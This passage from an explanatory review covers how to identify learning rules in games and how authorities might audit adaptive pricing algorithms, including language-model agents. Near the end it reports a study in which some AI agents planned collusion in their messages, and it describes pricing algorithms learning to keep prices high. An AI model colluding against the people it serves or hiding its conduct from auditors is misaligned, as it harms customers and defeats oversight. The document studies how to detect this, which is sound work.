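Choices therefore depend only on the product $\lambda(1+\delta)$. If all attractions start at zero, a reinforcement learner with $\delta = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$ has the same choice probabilities in every round as a belief learner with $\delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, so no amount of data from this game could distinguish them.

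Different learning models can also make similar predictions in more complicated games. *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games* (Feltovich, 2000) found that both kinds of model predicted qualitatively similar play, with cycles around the equilibrium. Researchers can instead choose a game in which the models make different predictions. *Unobserved heterogeneity and equilibrium* (2004) describes an experiment with a two-person game designed for this purpose. Participants clearly differed in how they learned, but between them they followed only a few simple rules.

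### Recovery studies

In a recovery study, researchers simulate players who follow a known rule and then check whether a statistical method can identify it. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning* (2001), Salmon tested four methods this way and found that all of them had difficulty telling the rules apart. The main danger is that a wrong rule may pass the usual tests. In their review *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine cite this finding as one reason for not covering more of the research that fits learning rules to experimental data.

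In *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, James and Reagle (2013) looked for the cause. They simulated EWA bidders in an ordinary sealed-bid auction and in a procedure where the bidder competes against a randomly drawn price. When they changed the learning parameters but kept the random draws the same, the bidders' probabilities of making each possible bid after 50 rounds often hardly changed. In the random-price procedure, reinforcement learning with a perfect memory was statistically indistinguishable from a form of fictitious play for most values of $\kappa$, the parameter that determines whether attractions behave like averages or totals.

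James and Reagle then kept the parameters the same and changed the random draws. In the random-price procedure, the bid probabilities usually differed so much that someone using a standard test would have wrongly concluded that the bidders followed different rules. This second result is less of a problem for an observer who knows what each bidder experienced, because the observer can account for that history in a likelihood comparison. James and Reagle also compared the bidders only at the end of the 50 rounds, and the full sequence of bids would contain more information.

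Ichimura and Bracht studied an easier problem, in which the observer already knows that the player is a reinforcement learner and only has to estimate its parameters. They simulated one pair of players in matching pennies, 100 times for each setting. The table shows how much the estimates of the retention rate varied (their standard deviation):

| Rounds | True retention rate 0.8 | True retention rate 0.2 |
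|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 125 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Short memories are harder to measure because each round affects only the next few choices. Initial preferences are even harder to measure because their influence fades, so a longer game adds almost no information about them. Five pairs playing 40 rounds gave better estimates of these preferences than one pair playing 200, so Ichimura and Bracht recommend shorter games with more players. An observer with access to a program can get the same benefit by restarting it many times.

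Fitting one set of parameters to players who differ can also severely bias the comparison between learning rules towards reinforcement learning, as Wilcox (2006) showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*. For example, one player might show heads 70% of the time and another 30%, with neither learning anything. In their combined record, a player who has just shown heads shows heads again 58% of the time. A reinforcement rule can pick up this pattern because it favours actions that the player has used successfully, but fictitious play cannot because it depends only on the opponent's actions.

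Players may also change their rule during the game. Salmon's follow-up experiment in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games* found signs that people do this. A comparison that assumes one rule throughout may then select a rule the player never used.

### Recovery tests with AI agents

Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent recovery of the parameters for each winning rule in their rock–paper–scissors experiment, so if the winning rule is right, its estimated parameters are probably about right too. This does not show whether the method would have picked the right rule, which is Salmon's question.

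Runs of the same language model are nearly identical, which should reduce Wilcox's bias as long as researchers don't combine different models or prompts. But this also removes the variation that helps researchers check what a parameter means. In the inspection game, people with a higher estimated weight on the opponent's reaction switched actions more often and earned more, as the influence model predicts. These links were weaker and incomplete among the language models, and Sohail and colleagues consider them interpretable only for people.

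Another check is to simulate the winning rule and compare its play with the agent's. Sohail and colleagues simulated each winner 2,000 times in the inspection game. For the share of rounds worked, for example, they accepted a match only if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 5 percentage points of the observed average. This check showed that the reinforcement label was misleading for two of the models that almost always shirked. It can reject a rule that could not have produced the agent's play, but more than one rule may pass.

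As another safeguard, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each player's moves without specifying a learning rule. If such a network predicts much better than every rule on the list, the list is probably missing something important. A rule that predicts well still may not be the one the agent uses, so Xie and colleagues controlled the opponent and changed the information available to the model.

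### Switching the opponent's play

An auditor can find out more about how an agent learns by changing one condition at a time than by studying a long record of ordinary play. This works especially well with software, because the auditor can start several copies from the same point and continue the game differently with each. The predictions below follow from the learning rules, but several of these probes still need testing on agents whose rule is known.

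The simplest probe is to have the opponent play heads for many rounds and then switch to tails, and to count the rounds until the agent follows. The opponent must switch on a fixed schedule, so that the agent's play does not affect the timing. A belief-based learner should switch once the new observations outweigh the old. A payoff-based learner should usually need to try tails first. A strategic learner may switch early if it predicts the change, or respond oddly if it wrongly assumes the opponent is reacting to it.

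Varying the length of the first run helps to measure an agent's memory. As calculated earlier, an ordinary fictitious player's lag grows with the length of the run, while the lag of a player with a retention rate of 0.9 hardly changes once the run is long.

An observer cannot identify the family from the lag alone. Suppose a Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.3 and counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0. After a long run of heads, its attraction is about 1 for heads and 0 for tails. One win with tails raises the attraction of tails to 0.3, and four losses with heads reduce the attraction of heads to 0.24. The Q-learner can therefore switch after about five rounds, sooner than the 7 rounds that a fictitious player with a retention rate of 0.9 needs. An observer who took a short lag as a sign of belief learning would misclassify the Q-learner.

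An auditor can resolve this case by changing only the agent's own actions in the record. In both versions, Odd has just shown five tails. In the first, the Q-learner showed heads each time and lost all five rounds. Its attraction is 0.17 for heads and still 0 for tails, so it still prefers heads. In the second, it showed tails in the fifth round and won, which leaves heads at 0.24 and tails at 0.3, so it prefers tails. A fictitious player makes the same choice in both versions because Odd's coins are the same. An influence learner leans slightly towards heads if it has just shown tails, because it expects Odd to react by showing heads more often.

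An auditor can easily test a language model on two versions of the record if the model reads the record from its prompt. Xie and colleagues used a related method, giving models the same recorded history while varying the information about the opponent. A program that stores its attractions internally would have to play through both versions, unless the auditor had access to its memory.

### Showing or hiding forgone payoffs

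In another probe, every copy of the agent sees its own payoff in each round, and some copies also see what the other action would have earned. A strictly payoff-based learner should behave the same way in both conditions. Belief-based and strategic learners should adapt faster with the extra information, but only if they cannot work it out themselves, so the auditor must also hide the opponent's action or the agent's payoff matrix.

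In the example with the lost penny, a learner that gives forgone payoffs full weight shows heads 35% of the time if it sees those payoffs and 43% if it does not. A conventional test needs about 730 fresh copies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the learner gives forgone payoffs half weight, as Camerer and Ho estimated for people, it shows heads 39% and 43% of the time, and the test needs about 2,900 copies in each condition. More sensitive agents require far fewer copies. With $\lambda = 5$ and full weight, the agent shows heads 5% and 18% of the time, and about 85 copies in each condition are enough.

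A language model might also respond to the extra text rather than the information in it. Showing some copies of the model irrelevant numbers in the same format would help rule this out. The direction of the response matters too. In one test of a trained model, Xie and colleagues swapped the correct opponent beliefs for shuffled ones. Some of the model's actions changed, but the researchers found no clear sign that the correct beliefs improved its forecasts.

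### Changing the opponent's payoffs

Payoff-based and belief-based learners ignore the opponent's payoffs, so a change in those payoffs should not affect them until the opponent's play changes. A strategic learner can respond at once. According to Camerer and colleagues, most learning models assume that players ignore other players' payoffs, but the evidence suggests that people consider them.

Matching pennies gives a clean version of this probe. The agent plays Odd against a program that tosses a fair coin. The auditor announces that Even's prize for matching on heads has risen from 1 to 7, but the program keeps tossing the same coin. A strategic Odd should expect Even to favour heads and so show tails more often. If Odd moves to the new equilibrium, it will show tails 80% of the time, and about 24 first rounds from fresh copies would give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of equilibrium play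 over a fair coin. Only choices Odd makes before seeing Even's next toss are fully reliable, because after that any learner can respond to Even's actual play.

An agent might also avoid heads just because a large number appeared next to it. As a control, the auditor can raise both of Even's payoffs against heads by 6. This gives Even 7 for matching on heads, as before, but 5 for showing tails against heads. The gap between Even's two options is the same as in the original game, so a strategic Odd has no reason to change how it plays.

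A response to the real change shows that the agent uses the opponent's payoffs, but the agent may have calculated the equilibrium without learning anything about this opponent. A lack of response is weaker evidence, because a strategic agent may think that Even has not noticed the new prize, or may predict Even from past play alone.

### Fixed and changing partners

Strategic teaching benefits a player only if it meets the same opponent again or if later opponents can see what happened. In the quantity-setting market described earlier, a seller that raises output from 36 to 54 against the best-reply program recovers its first-round loss after two more rounds with the same partner. If it meets a new partner every round, and none has seen its earlier choices, it takes that loss every time. A seller that teaches should therefore produce 54 with a fixed partner and 36 with changing ones. A payoff-based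 or belief-based learner with a single record of past play should act the same way in both conditions if the partners behave alike.

Nyarko and Schotter ran both conditions with people, but they did so to compare how well the learning models fitted, not to detect teaching. Camerer and colleagues note that most learning models assume, contrary to the evidence on people, that matching has no effect.

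Learners that do not teach may also respond to this change, which makes the result hard to interpret. A belief-based learner may keep a separate record for each partner, which becomes useless if it never meets them again. Wang and colleagues had to modify the sophisticated EWA model for a similar reason, because the original assumed that players met new partners each round and so could not adapt to a particular opponent's history. A Q-learner that uses recent prices as its state can also learn that cutting prices is costly with a fixed partner, without modelling the partner as a learner. A response to this probe therefore shows that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it keeps the same partner, but does not show why.

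### Detecting a change during play

An observer may also want to know when an agent starts using a different rule. Assad and colleagues searched complete price records for the week with the sharpest change. A cumulative sum, a method used in industrial quality control, can raise an alarm while the data are still coming in:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p^{\text{new}}_t(a_t)}{p^{\text{old}}_t(a_t)}\right).$$

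The observer specifies both the old and the new behaviour and starts the sum at zero. Actions that fit the new behaviour better raise the sum, and actions that fit the old one better lower it, but never below zero. The observer raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long period of the old behaviour cannot build up a deficit that delays the alarm.

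If the old behaviour is a fair coin and the new one is 70% heads, each heads adds 0.34 to the sum and each tails subtracts 0.51. After heads, heads, tails, heads and heads, the sum is 0.84. After the change, the sum rises by 0.082 per round on average.

A threshold of $h$ guarantees that false alarms are at least $e^h$ rounds apart on average, and the delay in detecting a real change is roughly $h$ divided by the nats per round. A threshold of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, therefore guarantees at most one false alarm per 10,000 rounds on average, with a delay of about 9.2/0.082, or 112 rounds. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 28 rounds. The guarantee is conservative, and a standard approximation suggests that setting the threshold by simulation for the same false alarm rate could reduce the delay in this example to about 70 rounds.

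False alarms become more frequent when an observer monitors many agents. If each of 1,000 sellers triggers one false alarm in 10,000 rounds, the observer will get one about every ten rounds. Reducing this to one in 10,000 rounds for the whole group raises the threshold that guarantees the rate to 16.1 and the delay to about 196 rounds. The delay is much shorter if the change is obvious. When a seller switches from choosing one of two prices 95% of the time to choosing the other 95% of the time, each round adds an average of 2.65 nats of evidence, which reaches the original threshold in about four rounds.

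To detect a change in how an agent behaves, an observer should compare its actions with the predictions of its learning rule, not with a fixed frequency. A fictitious player that switches from heads to tails after its opponent does is still following the same rule. An observer who expects it to keep showing heads will raise a false alarm, but one who updates the fictitious-play prediction after each round will not. The observer must know the rule reasonably well beforehand. An alarm also does not show whether the new behaviour harms anyone, which needs separate tests.

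### Choosing a probe

In the table, "inferred" means that the expected signal was deduced from the learning rules rather than observed in a test on agents whose rule was known.

| Probe | Signal | Data needed | Blind spot | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the opponent's play | The lag, and whether it grows with the length of the earlier run | Repeated switches after short and long runs | A payoff-based learner with a short memory can look belief-based | Inferred; the earlier switching experiments with people measured adaptation, not the family |
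| Change the agent's own past actions | After a switch, a payoff-based learner follows its successful trial, while a fictitious player's choice stays the same | Copies of the agent and a record the auditor can edit | Some games make the families respond alike | Inferred |
| Show or hide forgone payoffs | A response that uses the information rules out a strictly payoff-based learner | From about 85 to several thousand copies per condition in the examples | The agent may calculate the payoffs itself or react to the extra text | Inferred |
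| Change the opponent's payoffs first | An immediate response suggests a strategic agent | About 24 first rounds if the response is strong, plus a control | The agent may calculate an equilibrium without learning | Inferred |
| Compare fixed and changing partners | Short-term sacrifices only with a fixed partner suggest teaching | Many games with partners that behave alike | Q-learners and learners with separate records may also respond | Partly tested: people have played in both conditions, but not to identify teachers |
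| Supply the opponent's belief | Better choices show that the agent can use a belief | An opponent whose belief the auditor knows | Does not show that the agent forms beliefs itself | Tested by Xie and colleagues on GPT-5.4 |
| Use a game in which the rules disagree | Choices that fit only one candidate rule | A specially designed game and separate records for each player | The agent may use another rule in its usual game | Tested with people in *Unobserved heterogeneity and equilibrium* |

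## Auditing adaptive pricing agents

A competition authority usually cares less about which learning rule a seller uses than about whether the seller is competing. It can rarely determine this from prices alone, because competing sellers may also charge high prices, or change them together, when demand is strong or their inputs cost more. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) notes that screens for such patterns rely heavily on the analyst's model of the market. A price record also does not show how a seller would have reacted to prices its rivals never charged.

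Researchers have therefore designed audits that use other evidence. The least intrusive audit requires only the seller's own pricing log. Others require permission to retrain a pricing algorithm or to query a frozen copy of it.

### The seller's own log

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed testing whether a seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, is low. For each round, the log contains the price the seller posted, the quantity it sold, and the probability its algorithm gave to each possible price. The auditor does not need the source code or the rivals' prices. The test has four steps:

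1. **Estimate demand at every price.** The auditor divides the quantity sold by the probability of the price posted and enters zero for all other prices in that round, much as the payoff-based variant of exponential weights does with payoffs.
2. **Find the best replacement for each price.** The auditor treats each price as an action and calculates swap regret from these estimates.
3. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor repeats the calculation for every unit cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
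4. **Add a margin of error.** The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target level of regret.

Let $\pi_t(p)$ be the probability of price $p$ in round $t$, $\hat x_t(p)$ the estimated demand at that price, and $c$ the unit cost. The estimated regret is

$$\hat R(c) = \sum_{p}\max_{p'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(p)\big[(p'-c)\,\hat x_t(p')-(p-c)\,\hat x_t(p)\big].$$

The margin of error grows when the seller rarely experiments, so a seller whose log contains too little information fails the audit even if it was competing.

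### Why low ordinary regret is not enough

An example from the 2024 paper shows how private information can cause a test of ordinary regret to miss high prices. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each customer's values for the two products are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The customer buys the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither is worth its price. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

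Suppose Seller 2 charges 0.66, and Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges those customers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning an average of 0.178 per customer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so Seller 1 has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, and swap regret includes this missed profit.

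An audit based on ordinary regret can also miss high prices when nobody has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller steers the other, a mean-based learner, into charging high prices for a large share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in competition, and both have vanishing ordinary regret. In the manipulation game described earlier, by contrast, the leader had high regret.

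A seller with low swap regret can also end up charging high prices if a rival steers it, but then the rival has high swap regret. An auditor who tests every seller would catch the rival. If all sellers have vanishing swap regret, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which each price a seller uses is a best reply to what its rivals charge when it uses that price. Sellers can meet this standard and still move their prices together. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, when they know demand is higher.

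### How much data the test needs

Let $k$ be the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\pi$ the lowest probability the algorithm gives to any price, and $\alpha$ the accepted risk of a wrong verdict. The 2024 test is guaranteed to pass sellers with regret up to $r$ and fail those with regret of $2r$ or more, each with probability $1-\alpha$, if the number of rounds is at least

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

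With five prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 2%, a target regret of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, this comes to about 90 million rounds. A seller that changes its price every 15 minutes would need more than 2,500 years, while a website that draws a new price for each of a million daily visitors would need three months. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

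The experimentation also costs the seller money. Hartline and colleagues (2024) show how to add it to an existing algorithm by having the algorithm pick a price at random in a fixed share of rounds. Giving each of five prices a probability of at least 2% requires random pricing in 10% of rounds. This could add up to 0.1 to the seller's regret, which is the entire regret target in this example. Experimenting half as often would halve that cost but nearly quadruple the number of rounds needed.

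### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 test requires the algorithm to give every price some probability in every round. A seller may have good reason to avoid certain prices, so the 2025 refinement drops this requirement. For a price the seller would never have posted, the auditor assumes the worst case, which is the highest demand consistent with the data. Because demand cannot rise with price, this is the demand at the next lower price the seller did use. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

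This works well if the seller only skips a price close to one it uses, such as 3.00 when it charges 2.99, but badly if the seller hardly experiments. In the example market, Seller 1 earns 0.159 per customer at the equilibrium price of 0.50. If it never charged anything else, the auditor would have to assume that it could have attracted every customer at 0.45 and earned 0.35 per customer. The seller would appear to have a regret of 0.19, even though it always charged its competitive price.

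Hartline and colleagues prove that no test can be more lenient than theirs and still reliably fail high-regret sellers. They also let the auditor estimate the algorithm's probability of posting each price from how often it posted that price, provided these probabilities change slowly. Nobody has yet designed a test for that condition.

### Results that depend on the assumed cost

Auditing is harder when the auditor does not know a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated the example market 100 times with two Q-learners that do not remember past prices. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, well above the highest-paying equilibrium at 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost,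 but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

A price of 0.60 would be the best reply to 0.65 for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, so the auditor needs outside evidence on costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. Their method also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout, which would be wrong for a petrol station whose wholesale price changes daily.

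The simulation compares the estimated regret with the threshold, without the margin of error from the fourth step. With 19 prices and random trials in 1% of rounds, that margin would be about 150 after a million rounds. No seller could earn more than 0.85 per round, so no seller could pass the complete test with this data. The formula allows for the worst case, but the estimates in the simulation were much closer to the truth, so a better statistical method might make the test practical.

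### Competitive conduct and collusion

High swap regret shows that a seller missed a more profitable price, but not whether it was colluding, trying to lead its rivals to higher prices, or using a bad algorithm. Hartline therefore presents low swap regret as a definition of competitive behaviour, which he considers easier to define than collusion.

Hartline and colleagues accept that some harmless sellers would fail the audit. They argue that this matters little because good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking seller has no reason to use a bad one. The argument is weaker for a small firm with too few sales to learn from.

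The definition also rules out some sophisticated learners, such as algorithms that compare their profit with what they would have earned under another policy *if their rivals had reacted to it*. Sellers who learn this way may settle on high prices that are not best replies in the stage game. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues classed these outcomes as collusion, although each seller may only be anticipating its rivals' reactions. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement to hold sellers liable, so failing the test would not in itself break current US law.

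### Retraining one algorithm

Regulators could instead try to prevent collusion by restricting what information algorithms can use. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested that algorithms in a simple market like the one Calvano and colleagues simulated should not be allowed to base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud tested this idea with Q-learners whose only input was their own last price. Over 100 simulations, their profits still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive level.

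When Courthoud made one of these algorithms undercut its rival, it earned more in that round. It then punished itself by lowering its own price even further for a few rounds and earned less, while the rival, which could not see the change, kept its price high. The algorithm could have profited by undercutting several times in a row, but late in training it rarely tried this. An algorithm that picks a random price in 1% of rounds does so twice in a row only about once in 10,000 rounds.

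More recent work suggests that inputs still matter. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information their algorithms use. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) shows that the effect of this information depends on market conditions. Restricting inputs may therefore reduce collusion in some markets, but checking an algorithm's inputs cannot establish that it competes.

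Courthoud's test checks whether a seller could earn more against its rival. Once the algorithms have settled, the auditor freezes the rival's policy, resets the seller's algorithm to its starting rate of experimentation, and lets it learn again. In simulations of collusion, the retrained algorithm learned to exploit its rival and earned more, whether or not the algorithms could see each other's prices. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining changed nothing. Courthoud set that price by hand, so this easy case does not show how often the test would wrongly flag two algorithms that had learned to compete imperfectly.

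Courthoud's test also misses collusion that is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which is the most stable kind. If two patient sellers keep prices high with tit-for-tat, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a retrained seller won't find a more profitable strategy, because undercutting would lose it more in later rounds than it gained at first. Both sellers would fail the swap-regret test, though, because that test ignores the rival's reaction.

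Courthoud considers compulsory retraining unrealistic because firms would lose money while their algorithms experimented, and the auditor would have to stop every other algorithm in the market from learning. He therefore also tested a version that uses only one seller's past data. For each combination of recent prices and next price, the auditor looks up the latest profit and what happened next, then calculates the best policy from these records and compares it with the seller's actual policy.

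In the collusive simulations, the calculated policy consistently chose more competitive prices. Its profits were higher but very noisy when the algorithms saw only their own prices, and not significantly higher when they also saw their rival's. When the rival charged the competitive price, the calculation found no better strategy. Using old records makes the estimates less noisy, but the rival may have changed its behavior since then. As in the swap-regret test, the seller must also have tried enough different prices.

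### Querying a frozen policy

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes an audit for authorities that can query sellers' algorithms but cannot see their code or training data. The auditor freezes each algorithm and asks what price it would choose after every possible combination of recent prices. Each combination is a state, and the prices the algorithms choose determine the next state. Drawing an arrow from each state to the next gives a strategy graph. Since there are finitely many states, every path ends in a state or cycle that repeats forever, called an attractor.

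With two sellers, three prices and one round of memory, there are nine states. If both sellers always charge the low price, every state leads directly to low prices. Suppose instead that they charge the high price, but answer any departure from it with one round of low prices before returning. Seven states then lead to low prices first, and only from there to the attractor at high prices. The two graphs have quite different shapes:

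| Measure | Always low prices | High prices with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness: the most states whose path runs through one state outside the attractor | 1 | 8 |
| Attractor in-degree: states that lead directly into the attractor, including itself | 9 | 2 |
| Average number of steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose these measures by studying all 101 equilibria of a three-price game. They added the share of states that lead to the main attractor and the number of separate attractors. They then compared all five measures with the profit-based collusion index in 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 prices, and in two further sets of simulations. One used a different version of Q-learning. The other combined 500 pairs that had trained together with 500 pairs of strangers, among whom collusion mostly broke down. The correlations were:

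| Measure | Known equilibria | Q-learners | Other version of Q-learning | Partners and strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average path length | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Share of states leading to main attractor | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Number of attractors | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

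Maximum betweenness and attractor in-degree were the most reliable measures. But the correlation of 0.67 across the 1,800 pairs pools sellers with very different degrees of patience. Maximum betweenness had a correlation of only 0.27 with the index among pairs with a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95, where collusion was common. Even at 0.95, many pairs did not fit the pattern, and there is no established cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive.

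The shape of the graph also does not show whether prices are high. A bottleneck could come from an operational constraint, or from the algorithm's arbitrary answer to a situation that was rare in training. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore suggest using the graph to decide which sellers to investigate. They describe related work by Zhou (2026) that uses the price level at each attractor.

Some collusive strategies leave no bottleneck. If sellers respond to a price cut by charging low prices forever, the high-price state is separate from the main part of the graph. This was true of 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive, though the Q-learners rarely learned such strategies. Tit-for-tat causes a similar problem. With two prices, two tit-for-tat sellers stay at high prices if they start there, but after a single price cut they take turns undercutting each other, and there is no path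 back to high prices for the auditor to find.

The number of queries grows quickly with the length of memory and the number of sellers. Two sellers with 15 prices and one round of memory have 225 states. With two rounds of memory they have 50,625, and adding a third seller raises that to more than 11 million. The auditor could sample some of these states, but might miss the ones that contain the punishment. The auditor must also check that the frozen policy is the one the seller uses.

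### Where the three audits disagree

The three tests check for different things, so they can give different results for the same sellers. The results below follow from how each test works, assuming ample data and known costs. Nobody has yet compared all three on one set of algorithms.

| Sellers | Swap regret | Retraining | Strategy graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete at the equilibrium price | Low | No gain | No bottleneck |
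| Collude in equilibrium, with one round of punishment | High | No gain | Bottleneck |
| Stuck at high prices without memory | High | Gain | No bottleneck |

The last row describes the Q-learners that charged 0.60 and 0.65. Their prices do not depend on what happened before, so every state leads directly to the attractor, as in the competitive graph. Swap regret would be the most useful of the three measures for an authority worried about any price above the competitive level, but one looking for punishment would need the graph.

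### Other kinds of agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Q-learners. The swap-regret test does not depend on the learning rule, but it depends on how the agent experiments. Ordinary fictitious play never chooses at random, so its log contains little evidence about other prices. Exponential weights may give some prices such tiny probabilities that the test would need an enormous number of rounds. Designers would have to add random trials to both. Belief-based learners are also difficult to audit by freezing them. If the auditor stops a fictitious player from updating its beliefs, the player posts the same price in every state, so the strategy graph shows no punishment, however high that price is.

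A strategic seller that keeps its price high to teach its rivals will have high swap regret while doing so, even if it never communicates with them. Retraining could give a misleading result for such a seller, because a frozen rival cannot learn, and undercutting may therefore look more profitable than it would be in the real market. A frozen copy would also miss some of the behaviour of sellers that keep adapting during play, like those Luo and colleagues studied. The 10,000 rounds in that study would be far too few for the swap-regret guarantee in the earlier example.

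Language models are even harder to audit. Their answers can vary, so the auditor would have to repeat each query many times to estimate the probability of each price. A separate program could add random trials and keep the log. Retraining would need a new design, because the model has no rate of experimentation to reset. The auditor could instead let a new learner play against the model. If the prompt shows the last ten rounds, the auditor could not build a complete strategy graph, because two sellers with 15 possible prices each could have produced more than 10²³ histories.

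A language model's messages and written reasoning are extra evidence, but an auditor cannot rely on them alone. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that were supposed to cooperate on a task. Some agents planned collusion in their messages but did not act on it, so the plans had little effect on the result. This was not a pricing experiment, but it shows why an auditor should compare what agents write with the prices they charge.

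### Use by regulators

As of October 2026, there is no public sign that any regulator has adopted one of these tests, but authorities are paying attention to pricing algorithms. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information. PYMNTS's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Has Its Eye On ‘Algorithmic Collusion’* (May 2026) reported that the department's antitrust division was focusing more closely on such tools.

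Seattle and San Francisco have instead banned algorithmic pricing tools in housing, and New York has passed a similar law that faces a challenge, according to Mondaq's *Regulators consider a new theory on algorithmic coordination*. Enforcing a ban is easier than running a statistical audit because the authority only has to show that a landlord used the software. But as Hartline and colleagues point out, a ban also removes algorithms that would have made the market more competitive.
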